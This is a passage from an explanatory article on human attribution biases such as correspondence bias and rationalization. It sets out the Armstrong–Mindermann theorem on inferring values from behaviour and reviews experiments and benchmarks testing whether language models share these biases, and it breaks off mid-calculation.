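# Human attribution biases and rationalizations in language models trained on text

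## What are attribution biases, and why do they matter for learning values from text?

An attribution is an explanation of why someone did something or why an outcome came about. Suppose a colleague misses a deadline. One person in the office blames laziness, which is a dispositional cause, meaning one that lies in the person, as traits, attitudes and effort do. Another points out that two other reports were due the same week and that the data came in late. These are situational causes, which lie in circumstances such as orders, prices, luck and other people. When the manager asks, the colleague says the report was worth holding back until it was right. This explanation is harder to classify, because it could be true or it could have occurred to the colleague only after the deadline had passed.

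Social psychologists have argued for decades that people's attributions, their explanations of why people act as they do, are biased in consistent ways. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about people mostly from what people write, so they may have learned the same biases. This matters because of a proposal to use language models to work out what people value. A model that misreads people in a consistent way would make consistent errors about their values.

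### How people explain one another

Explanations like these can be judged by a simple rule that psychologists call discounting. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, illustrate it with a balloon. If a balloon rises on a windy day, it may contain helium, but the wind may also have lifted it, and we can't tell which from the rise alone. Likewise, an observer shouldn't conclude from the missed deadline that the colleague is lazy if the workload is enough to explain it. Correspondence bias, which many textbooks call the fundamental attribution error, is the tendency to infer a matching trait or attitude from behaviour that the situation largely explains. People may well accept the discounting rule in the abstract and still break it in practice.

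People seem to be more generous with themselves than with others. Under the actor–observer asymmetry, people explain their own conduct by their situation and the same conduct in others by character. A colleague might explain their own delay by pointing to late data, but wonder about someone else's work ethic. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) traces the idea to Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett, who put much of the asymmetry down to attention. It can arise even without vanity, because the person acting is looking at the situation while the observer is looking at the person.

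Pronin and colleagues connect this to naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is and that people who disagree must therefore be ignorant, irrational or biased. A manager who thinks the deadline is obviously reasonable has to find something wrong with the colleague who calls it unreasonable.

People also tend to suspect the motives of other groups. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) use the term "motive-attribution asymmetry" for the tendency to believe that one's own side acts from love for its members while the other side acts from hatred. They use "bias" to mean a tendency in how people respond, not necessarily an error. This distinction also applies to language models, since a model can show the same tendency as people and still be right in a given case, or make an error without showing that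 tendency.

The colleague's remark about holding the report back may be a rationalization, meaning a reason given after an act that makes it look sensible or decent but did not produce it. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes rationalization as the reverse of rational action. Instead of working out what to do from beliefs and desires, a person who has already acted makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often then adopts them. Cushman's example is an infant who pulls back from a ledge by instinct and concludes that heights are dangerous. That belief doesn't explain why the infant moved, but it is a good one to hold from then on. Cushman argues that the function of rationalization is to make information from instincts, habits and social norms available to reasoning. The colleague who started late out of habit may likewise come to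 care about careful work through claiming to. This complicates learning people's values, because a rationalization can be wrong about why someone acted and still be a fair guide to what they will want next.

These habits all belong to folk psychology, the everyday theory of beliefs, desires and traits that people use to explain and predict one another. Philosophers disagree about whether "theory" is the right word and about where the ability comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised 2021) covers the views that evolution supplied it, that children build it up much as scientists build theories, and that people inherit it through culture, as they do reading. It also introduces a hypothesis that folk psychology is rooted in a special kind of storytelling. If culture and stories carry even part of it, we would expect a system trained on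 text to pick up a good deal of it.

### Where a language model's picture of people comes from

In pretraining, the first of two stages in building a language model, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. It guesses what comes next in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts it to make its next guess a little better. To do well on a sentence that begins "She missed the deadline because", the model has to learn what sort of reason writers tend to give. It learns about events only through text such as novels, news reports, complaints, apologies and arguments, in which someone has already decided what to mention and whom to blame. Pretraining therefore rewards the model for matching the reasons people write down, which may not be the reasons people act on.

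Post-training is the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In one common method, people called annotators judge the model's answers, and further training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely say what role these judgments are meant to play. Annotators might be standing in for the designers, or they might be providing independent evidence about moral and social facts. If annotators tend to prefer answers that explain what people do by their character, their judgments are faulty as evidence, but as a stand-in for the designers' judgments they are faulty only if the designers would have judged differently. Post-training is also a growing part of how models improve, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of this year's International AI Safety Report.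 Much of it now consists of refining models for specific tasks, such as mathematics and programming, that don't involve judging anyone's motives.

A model's picture of people comes first from writing, and then from people's opinions of the model's own writing. Nobody routinely checks that picture, at either stage, against the real reasons people did things.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal what people want

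Learning values from people's behaviour instead of their explanations is also difficult, because people make mistakes. Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices suggest they want. The equivalent of using revealed preferences in AI is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and infers the goals behind it. To do this, the program has to distinguish mistakes from behaviour that reflects those goals.

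Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour can't settle this. Their set-up has three parts. A policy π states what a person does in every situation. A reward function R states what the person wants, by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns wants into conduct: it takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. A planner and a reward together explain the person if

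p(R) = π.

The observer sees only the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows all of π, and the environment too, so further observation would add nothing. The observer still can't recover the reward function R, because very different pairs of planner and reward function give the same π.

In one such pair, the planner p is rational and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function R assigns 1 to whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Then p(R) = π. Under this interpretation, the colleague wanted to miss the deadline and acted rationally to do so.

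Now reverse both halves. Define the planner −p as the one that treats any reward as if it were its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Give this anti-rational planner the reward −R and the two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Here the colleague hated missing the deadline and, at every step, chose the available action they hated most. The trick works for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, including sensible ones.

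Finally, a planner could ignore the reward and always return π. Paired with a reward of zero everywhere, it describes a colleague who acts by reflex and wants nothing. It also fits with any other reward, which proves the general theorem that for every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two. The explanation most people would accept, that the colleague wanted to be on time and underestimated the work, is another planner-reward pair and fits the behaviour no better than the others.

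Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone cannot determine both what an agent wants and how well it pursues it. This result, the value–rationality underdetermination, can be confused with an older problem. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) restates the older problem, which is that many different values can lead to the same behaviour even if a person pursues their values effectively. Watching an effective person in enough different environments removes much of that ambiguity, but it doesn't help an observer who doesn't know how effective the person is. The potential harm is large in principle, because whatever an assistant does for someone whose reward function it can't determine, there is a possible reward function under which its choice is at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

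The natural reply is that some of these explanations are silly, and that a scientist would throw them out by preferring the simplest account of the data. Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of the paper on why this fails. They measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour already contain the policy, since running p on R gives π. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. But each of the silly pairs takes only a few extra lines of code to build from π ("return π whatever the reward", for example). It follows that

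K(silly pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c,

where c is a small constant. The silly pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can get. Simplicity also can't separate a sensible pair from its mirror image, because putting a minus sign in front of both halves costs almost nothing. An observer relying on it could not tell what a person wants from the exact opposite.

The intended pair is probably much longer, though this is a conjecture supported by an informal argument. An accurate planner has to specify how people err and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay. The planner would need to specify why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what counts as a mistake also vary with the culture, the person and even the order of the questions. One study they cite found that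 Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so attributions are themselves part of what makes the right answer hard to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann also acknowledge a loophole, which is that program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the intended pair has a one-character name. The proofs assume a "reasonable" language, but that term has no settled definition.

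Engineers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often and make random slips. But human mistakes aren't random. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared this assumption with better models of human error and found that assuming noisy rationality can mislead a program so badly that it would do better to keep its initial guess. Getting even the type of error right made the program's inferences much better. An account of how people go wrong can't come from the behaviour, so someone has to supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann call what has to be added normative assumptions.

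### Borrowing the assumptions from a language model

The same theorem applies when people judge each other's wants and mistakes, yet they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a forerunner of the language-model proposal, suggests extracting those assumptions and giving them to the machine. The argument is that learning how people interpret each other would let you work out anyone's values, whereas learning one person's values only tells you about that person.

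Language models offer a way to extract these assumptions. Armstrong argues in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, a post written by early 2023, that the models have absorbed descriptions of them along with everything else in human text. His example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who objected that when Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game against the Deep Blue computer in 1997, it would be ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and failed. Armstrong agrees, but adds that a father playing his young daughter might be doing just that. Armstrong gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a story in which Kasparov makes a weak move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered yes. When the opponent was instead Kasparov's young daughter, whom he was trying to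 encourage, GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

These are easy cases, since the motive is nearly explicit in the story. But in the first answer, where the prompt mentioned a prize and a weak move, GPT-3 cited the money and also called Kasparov "passionate about chess", which wasn't in the prompt. This is an example of a model filling a gap in the story with a character trait, though the trait is harmless here and very likely true of Kasparov.

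One good objection from readers of the post was that sentences of the form "she did this, so she must want that" are rare in text and often inaccurate, because people find it hard to put their goals into words. Text might be more reliable about what people do given their goals, in which case it would be better to have the model predict behaviour from candidate goals and then search for the goals that fit. Another reader repeated the test and got the sensible answers from a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, while the original version gave creative but unhelpful replies. Some of what Armstrong was drawing on may therefore have come from post-training and OpenAI's choices in it. Armstrong himself worried that a model may handle the words "human flourishing" well without meaning what people mean by them.

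Models have improved a lot since then, and there is better evidence that they know something about what people want. In the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. That is impressive, but a model could predict which life people pick and still misjudge why a particular person acted as they did, and the proposal depends on getting those reasons right.

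Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, real observers don't know the environment perfectly, so they could attribute a missed deadline to a colleague's goals, planning, or circumstances. A model with correspondence bias would give too little weight to circumstances. Naive realism would lead it to treat disagreement as bad planning, and motive-attribution asymmetry would lead it to infer that an opponent's reward function includes hatred. If it believed rationalizations, it would infer a person's reward function from their own tidied-up account of why they acted.

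More observation would expose some of these mistakes. If the colleague's report arrives on time in a quiet week, laziness becomes a less likely explanation for the earlier delay. But as the theorem shows, a mistake about which parts of someone's behavior reflect wants and which are errors can fit everything the person ever does, so an assistant could misread someone for years without making a wrong prediction. Other people's agreement with the assistant wouldn't be much reassurance either, since people who share a bias will also agree with each other.

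Researchers can test whether language models have these biases by asking a model to explain other people's behaviour, to play a person, or to explain its own answers. These tests measure different things. A model might describe people fairly but still play them as caricatures, and neither result would show whether its explanations of its own answers are rationalizations. The proposal to infer values depends most directly on how a model explains other people's behaviour.

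## How far do people over-attribute behaviour to character?

Psychologists usually test for correspondence bias by controlling someone's situation and then asking observers what that person is like. The main result is one of the most reliable in social psychology, but psychologists agree much less about whether it shows bad reasoning. Anyone testing a language model for the same bias faces that disagreement too, because they have to decide what the right answer is.

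### The essay experiments

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked 51 students at Duke University to read an exam answer about Castro's Cuba and estimate the writer's true attitude. The answer was about 200 words long and of roughly C+ quality, and it either defended Castro or attacked him. Above it was the exam question, which required the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, required the writer to criticise it, or left the choice open. The students predicted the writer's responses to ten statements, which gave an attitude score from 10 (strongly anti-Castro) to 70 (strongly pro-Castro).

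When writers had chosen their side, readers rated how favourable the pro-Castro writer was to Castro at 59.62 on average, and the anti-Castro writer at 17.38. When readers knew that an instructor's exam question had dictated the side, the averages were closer, at 44.10 and 22.87, but readers still thought the writer who argued for Castro was much friendlier to him.

Some readers may have missed the instruction or not believed it, so Jones and Harris ran a second experiment with 97 students, in which a debating team's adviser picked the side. This time they asked readers how free the debater had been, and those who read the assigned pro-Castro speech put it at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers first had to write an assigned speech themselves, which made no systematic difference. A third experiment used taped speeches about racial segregation by a student from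 New Jersey or Georgia. The speaker had a list of ready-made arguments, so a competent speech was weaker evidence of conviction.

The table gives the average scores. Higher scores are more pro-Castro in the first two rows and more anti-segregation in the last two, which use a scale from 15 to 105. The final column shows how much of the gap between the "pro" and "anti" speakers remained when someone else chose their side.

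| Topic and setting | Chosen, pro | Chosen, anti | Assigned, pro | Assigned, anti | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam answer | 59.6 | 17.4 | 44.1 | 22.9 | 50% |
| Castro, debate speech | 57.7 | 22.9 | 41.3 | 23.7 | 51% |
| Segregation, Northern speaker | 37.7 | 90.1 | 59.7 | 89.5 | 57% |
| Segregation, Southern speaker | 28.9 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 73.2 | 49% |

Observers in these experiments took the situation into account and removed about half of the gap, although people often summarise the results by saying that observers ignore the situation. Observers also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, the variance for the assigned pro-Castro essay was more than eight times as large as for any other essay. Some readers seem to have relied mostly on what the essay argued, while others discounted it almost entirely.

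Readers also gave too little weight to instructions when a speaker resisted them. A debater who is told to attack Castro but gives a balanced speech has partly defied the adviser, which suggests some sympathy for Castro. Yet readers scored these debaters at about 40, no higher than debaters who had followed an order to defend him.

Researchers have replicated the basic finding. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many laboratories, included an essay study of this type. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as successful in its entry *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*.

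### The quiz experiment

Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz found a similar effect for ability in 1977. They arbitrarily assigned people to be questioners or contestants in a mock quiz show. The questioners wrote difficult questions about obscure things they happened to know, and contestants got about four in ten right, according to 1Cademy's *Quizmaster Study Findings*, a summary drawn from a textbook. Contestants and observers rated the questioners as more knowledgeable, but the questioners did not rate themselves higher.

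The quiz experiment is clearer evidence of a mistake than the essay experiments, because the roles were arbitrary. Questioners and contestants should have been about equally knowledgeable on average, so observers who consistently rated questioners higher were wrong on average. Most people could write ten questions that a stranger would struggle with. Psychologists still use the set-up to make one person look more competent than another, as Terache, Demoulin and Yzerbyt did in *Warmth and Competence in Interpersonal Comparisons*.

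### Four causes of the bias

Gilbert and Malone argue that psychologists have struggled to agree on what causes correspondence bias because it has at least four causes. In their account, an observer has to notice the situation, know how people usually behave in it, see the behaviour accurately, and then work out whether the behaviour goes beyond what the situation would produce. A mistake at any of these steps can make the behaviour seem to come from the person's character.

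The simplest cause of over-attribution is that observers don't know the situation. Social pressure is hard to see, and the threat or promise behind an action may have come days earlier. Gilbert and Malone explain the quiz result this way, although the questioner's advantage was not hidden. Observers also need to know how the person understood the situation, because people act on that understanding. A senator who gives a speech for abortion rights to a feminist organisation may be pandering, but she probably means what she says if she mistakenly thinks she is addressing Catholic priests.

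Even when observers know about a situation, they can have unrealistic expectations of how people behave in it. When the psychologist Steven Sherman asked students whether they would agree to write an essay against their own views, nearly three quarters predicted that they would refuse, but most people who receive such a request comply. Someone who expects refusal will infer too much about a person's character from compliance and too little from refusal. Observers of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter ordered people to give what they thought were electric shocks, tend to expect defiance. They therefore judge the people who obeyed too harshly and don't recognise how unusual it was to refuse.

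A third cause, inflated categorization, arises because expectations change what observers see. Melvin Snyder and Arthur Frankel showed people a silent film of a woman being interviewed and told them the topic was either politics or sex. Viewers who learned the topic after the film made allowances for it, and judged her to be a less anxious person if they were told it was sex than if they were told it was politics. Viewers who learned the topic beforehand did the opposite. Knowing that the topic was sex led them to expect nervousness, so they saw more of it in the same film than even an embarrassing topic could explain, and judged her to be a more anxious person.

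The last cause is incomplete correction. Observers seem to infer a trait quickly and then adjust for the situation, which takes effort. In an experiment by Gilbert and two colleagues, people watched a silent video of a nervous woman, with subtitles showing what she was discussing. Undistracted viewers allowed for the embarrassing topics. Viewers who had to memorise words as they watched did not make this adjustment, even when the words were the topics themselves.

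These causes don't always lead people to overestimate the role of character. Gilbert and Malone describe work by Douglas Krull in which busy observers who were trying to judge the topic, instead of the woman, overrated how stressful the topic was and didn't correct for her temperament. Similarly, when George Quattrone told people an essay writer's attitude and asked how much pressure the writer had been under, they attributed too much to the situation. People seem to overestimate whichever cause they are asked about, and experimenters have mostly asked about character.

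Gilbert and Malone also warn against using these experiments to estimate how common the bias is. Psychologists choose situations that affect behaviour more than people expect, because those are the interesting ones. A representative sample of everyday judgments might show a smaller bias, and the size of the bias may also vary between cultures.

### Do people excuse themselves?

The evidence for the actor–observer asymmetry is much weaker than the evidence for correspondence bias. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Bertram Malle pooled the results of 173 published studies. The average effect was between d = −0.016 and d = 0.095, depending on how he measured it. The statistic d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Correcting for possible publication bias, which arises when studies that find nothing are less likely to be published,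 brought the average to zero.

The exception was negative events, which people tended to explain by circumstances when they happened to themselves and by character when they happened to others. For positive events the pattern reversed, and people took credit for their own successes but attributed other people's to circumstances. This looks more like self-flattery than a general difference between actors and observers. A colleague who blames late data for a missed deadline may well credit their own diligence when the next report arrives early.

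Malle's result doesn't count against correspondence bias, since people could over-attribute their own behaviour to character as much as other people's. It shows how a weak finding can become textbook knowledge. Authors cited a handful of supportive studies for decades, while many studies with null or opposite results never reached the textbooks. A language model trained on those textbooks could describe the actor-observer asymmetry confidently without showing it, or show it because the textbooks describe it as typical of people.

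### When is inferring an attitude an error?

Jones and Harris concluded that their readers made more of the assigned essays than "a rational analysis" would suggest, but they didn't calculate what a rational reader would conclude. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this possible. Suppose that an instructor tells someone to write a pro-Castro essay. Let S mean that the writer supports Castro, O that the writer opposes him, and E that the writer produces the essay. Then

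P(S | E) = P(E | S) P(S) / [P(E | S) P(S) + P(E | O) P(O)].

Suppose that the reader starts out thinking that support and opposition are equally likely. If everyone complies with the assignment, then P(E | S) and P(E | O) are both 1, and the probability that the writer is a supporter is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 50%.

The essay says nothing about the writer's attitude. But if all supporters comply and only 80% of opponents do, the probability becomes

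0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 56%.

Some opponents have refused to write the essay, so slightly more of those who wrote it are supporters than opponents. A reader is therefore right to raise the estimated probability that a writer is a supporter from 50% to 56%, and only an increase beyond 56% is bias.

The probability also depends on how many students support Castro to begin with. If only 10% do, the same compliance rates raise the probability from 10% to about 12%. Incomplete compliance isn't informative by itself. If half of students support Castro and 80% of both supporters and opponents comply, the probability stays at 50%.

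Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, points out that an essay is no evidence of its writer's attitude only if the instructor also assigned sides without regard to the writers' views. If teachers tend to give students the side they prefer, the assignment itself is evidence. Jennings tested this with 246 people who read essays about the death penalty and learned that the author's side was random. Those who thought the author had some control over the side inferred an attitude of 1.21 in the direction of the essay, on a scale from −4 to 4. Those who understood that the author had no control still inferred 0.73. Misunderstanding therefore explains some of the effect but not most of it.

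Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, argue that the classic results are consistent with unbiased reasoning, because real situations rarely force everyone to comply. When Sherman instructed students to write an essay on a controversial topic, about 67% did. When Michael Morris and Richard Larrick repeated the Castro study, readers assumed that about 85% of people would comply, and drew conclusions about the writer that were consistent with that assumption.

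In Walker and colleagues' model, the probability a that someone writes the assigned essay depends on the strength of the situation, s, and the person's disposition, d:

log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d.

Walker and colleagues set s = 2 for an assignment, so 88% of neutral writers (d = 0) comply. With these numbers, an ideal reader, like Jones and Harris's readers, infers the writer's attitude strongly from a chosen essay and more weakly from an assigned one. The ideal reader ignores an assigned essay almost completely only when compliance is above about 98%.

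This is a good argument that some inference is rational, but it doesn't show that people infer the right amount. In the simpler example, suppose that writers who are free to choose always argue for their own side. A chosen essay then reveals the writer's attitude with certainty, and the gap between a pro-Castro and an anti-Castro writer is 100 percentage points. When an instructor assigns the sides and 80% of writers who disagree with their assigned side comply, a rational reader puts the probability that the writer supports Castro at 56% after a pro-Castro essay and 44% after an anti-Castro one, a gap of only 11 points.

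Jones and Harris's readers kept about half of the gap. In this example, keeping half would be right only if about a third of the people who disagreed with their assigned side complied. The comparison is rough because the readers rated how strong an attitude was, not how probable it was. But Walker and colleagues' model also implies low compliance among people who disagree. The 88% applies to neutral writers, and the model assumes that attitudes vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2.5. For an opponent of Castro one standard deviation from neutral, s + d = 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the chance of complying is only 38%. That is hard to believe, because it means most such students would refuse to answer an exam question.

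A reader might also learn something from how the writer argues. Jennings models this by assuming that an assigned writer compromises between their own attitude a and the requested position p. The expected position of the essay is

μ = a(1 − s) + ps,

where s now runs from 0 for no pressure to 1 for complete pressure. Jennings found that s = 0.6 closely reproduces the results of the first Castro experiment. With that value, a strong opponent at −3 whom an instructor asks for a strong defence at +3 should produce something close to neutral, at 0.6. Someone who believes this and reads a wholehearted defence of Castro has good reason to doubt that the writer is a strong opponent.

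Jennings distinguishes between a judgment that follows from the reader's beliefs and one that is accurate. When people read essays that other participants actually wrote on assignment, their estimates of the writers' attitudes are closer to the positions in the essays than to the attitudes the writers reported. So readers may be reasoning sensibly from a false belief about how much assigned work reflects its writer's own views. But such a belief can't fully explain the bias. *On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias* reports three experiments in which people had full information about the situation and its effect on behaviour. The bias persisted even when avoiding it required only a simple subtraction.

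People seem to over-attribute behaviour to character, but the error is smaller than the gap between the two assigned essays, because part of that gap is justified.

### What a test on a machine needs

Researchers testing a language model can avoid much of this argument by stating how strongly the situation influences behaviour. Jones and Harris left readers to guess how many students would refuse the assignment, so a reader's estimate of the writer's attitude also depended on that guess. In a prompt, researchers can state that all supporters and 80 out of 100 opponents wrote the essay, and that the instructor assigned sides at random. They can also vary the 80 to see whether the model's answer changes by the right amount.

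Measuring over-attribution requires comparing people's judgements with those a rational observer would make from the same information. Bayes' rule gives this standard for the essay and random assignment for the quiz. Many older studies instead asked people to rate whether the person or the situation caused the behaviour. Gilbert and Malone reject this measure because nearly all behaviour needs both, and compare it to asking whether a golf ball rolled because it was round or because someone hit it. A model's answer to the person-or-situation question could reflect its choice of words more than its beliefs about the person. People give too much weight to whichever cause they are judging, so a good test would also tell the model the writer's attitude and ask it to judge the pressure on the writer.

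Finally, the test needs a human baseline from people who answer the same questions in the same words. The scores of Duke students in the 1960s can't be the baseline for a new scenario, and an average alone would hide the kind of split that Jones and Harris found. Suppose the correct answer is 56%, people's average answer is 70% and a model's is 60%. The model has the human bias in a milder form. An answer of 50% would be the opposite mistake, because it leaves out evidence that should count, but a test that treated every inference from an assigned essay as an error would mark it correct.

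## Do language models over-attribute behaviour to character?

Nobody seems to have repeated the essay experiment or the quiz experiment on a language model. Researchers have instead tested whether a model changes its explanation when it switches from actor to observer, whether it attributes success to talent or luck, and whether it assigns blame as people do. Models show some human-like tendencies in these tests. But none of the tests compares a model's inference about someone's character with the inference that the evidence supports, so none measures correspondence bias properly. The tests also did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

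### Switching between actor and observer

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including one they label the fundamental attribution error. They mention the essay experiment as a way to measure this error but use a different design. Each test describes a controversial action twice, once as something the model did and once as something another person did. The model chooses between a dispositional and a situational explanation on a seven-point scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o filled in the details of the 1,000 tests, which are set in 200 business scenarios.

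A model gets the highest score if it blames the situation as actor and character as observer. For most biases in the study, the score is

m = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the model's two answers and k is 1 or −1, depending on the order of the options. On this formula, answers of 5 and 4 give a score of 0.2.

| Developer | Actor–observer scores |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.00, GPT-4o mini 0.10, GPT-4o 0.18 |
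| Meta | Llama 3.2 1B 0.05, Llama 3.2 3B −0.02, Llama 3.1 8B 0.00, Llama 3.1 70B 0.15, Llama 3.1 405B 0.18 |
| Google | Gemma 2 9B −0.01, Gemma 2 27B 0.12, Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.15, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.10 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Small 0.17, Mistral Large 0.19 |
| Microsoft | Phi-3.5 0.04, WizardLM-2 7B 0.10, WizardLM-2 8x22B 0.23 |
| Others | Claude 3 Haiku 0.05, Qwen2.5 72B 0.11, Yi-Large 0.11 |

The average score was 0.10, while a program that answered at random scored 0.03. Most models' answers therefore moved by less than one step on the scale. The larger models, all from 2024, tended to score higher. No model known to have fewer than ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored above 0.10.

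The test measures the actor–observer asymmetry, which is weak in people too. A model with correspondence bias can still score zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo would do so if it explained every action by character, whoever the actor was. The test also mixes two abilities, because the model has to play a manager in one half and judge a manager in the other.

In people, the asymmetry shows up mainly as self-flattery, which Malberg and colleagues tested separately. They told each model that it had succeeded or failed at a task and asked how far internal factors explained the result. The average score was 0.21, but Phi-3.5 scored 0.79 and GPT-4o 0.59, while Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored close to zero. The models hadn't done any of these tasks, so the scores measure how they play the role of someone who has succeeded or failed.

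*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark of failures by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote 200 records of failures that could plausibly be the fault of the agent or of something outside it. For example, a program might time out because of a bug in the code or a slow server. In half of the records an agent works for a human user, and in the other half one agent plans and another executes. Each model judged every record twice, choosing an internal or an external cause each time. It was told once to reflect on its own failure and once to audit another agent's.

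The models made the human-like switch, blaming circumstances as the actor but the agent as the observer, in 5% to 29% of human–agent cases and 23% to 31% of agent–agent cases. Every model made the opposite switch less often, in only 1% to 10% of cases, whereas random inconsistency would produce both switches about equally often. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model blamed the agent.

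| Model | Human–agent, as actor | Human–agent, as observer | Agent–agent, as actor | Agent–agent, as observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95 | 99 | 45 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 94 | 43 | 56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80 | 96 | 37 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 96 | 39 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55 | 80 | 35 | 61 |
| QwQ-32B | 77 | 92 | 32 | 53 |

In the 100 human–agent cases, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent 95 times even as the actor. The asymmetry could appear only in the other five cases, and it appeared in all of them. The resulting figure of 5% is therefore weak evidence that more capable models have a milder asymmetry, which is how Li and colleagues interpret it. In agent–agent cases, where GPT-5.1 blamed outside causes more often, its figure was 23%, the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

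Li and colleagues leave open why the models so often blamed the agent when the alternative was to blame a human user. Post-training may teach assistants to apologise instead of criticising users, a habit that would have little to do with how they judge people in general. The difference between the two roles may also arise simply because an auditor's job is to find faults. Since the records have no right answers, the benchmark can show that a model is inconsistent but not which of its two answers is wrong.

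Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to give the same explanation from both positions. This required failures with a known cause, so they used financial questions and database queries in which one step retrieves evidence and the next works out the answer. The agent that had to answer was at fault only if it had complete evidence and still got the answer wrong. GPT-5.1 wrote worked examples that start from a defensive or a critical explanation, check it against the evidence and reach the same conclusion either way. Qwen3-4B learned to imitate these examples, then practised on new cases and was rewarded for the right format, cause and answer, weighted 1, 2 and 4.

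The trained model made the human-like switch in 5.4% of the financial cases and 10.2% of the database cases. Three larger models that were only prompted to take both roles made it in 13.5% to 24.8% of the financial cases and 10.4% to 24.2% of the database cases, so the trained model was barely better than the best of them on database queries. Leaving out the reward for the right cause raised the trained model's rates to 16.8% and 27.2%, which suggests that this feedback accounted for much of the improvement. Such feedback would be hard to provide for judgments about people, because it is harder to check why a colleague missed a deadline than whether a document was missing.

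### Explaining other people's success and failure

For Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, models explained what happened to people. The 140,000 prompts describe someone who succeeds or fails, such as a student who wins a maths competition or fails a programming class. They offer four explanations, which are effort, ability, the difficulty of the task, and luck. Names and descriptions indicate the person's gender, nationality, race or religion. The score is

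d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck),

where each p is the probability that the model gives to an explanation. If it gives 40% to effort, 30% to ability, 20% to difficulty and 10% to luck, then d = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The score runs from −1 to 1 and isn't comparable with the d in Malle's meta-analysis.

Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest of the three main models, tended to attribute both success and failure to external causes, while Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B tended to attribute them to internal ones. Raj and colleagues also compared Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and they report that attributions shift from external to internal causes as model size increases.

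This could mean that correspondence bias grows with model size, or that the larger models are more accurate, since effort and ability are probably the main reasons people win maths competitions. There is no correct value of d to compare the results with, and the prompts use the kind of person-or-situation question that Gilbert and Malone reject.

The models also tended to explain other people's successes by internal causes and their failures by external ones. People explain their own results this way but tend to do the opposite for other people's, so the models' pattern is closer to the reverse of the human bias than to a copy of it.

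Comparing groups doesn't require knowing the right explanation, because the prompts differ only in who the person is. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men from the same groups, while white and black men received mostly external ones. The models often gave internal causes for failures by Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people. Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure. The results seem to fit that conclusion only partly, since few people would call the French or the Germans marginalised. The comparisons show that identity affects a model's explanations, but a model could have these stereotypes without relying too much on character overall.

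The best hint of over-attribution comes from prompts in which two people attempt the same task and both fail. The second failure is evidence that the task was hard. Suppose that half of all tasks are so hard that everyone fails, and that 20% of people fail the others through lack of effort or ability. After one failure, the probability that the task was hard is

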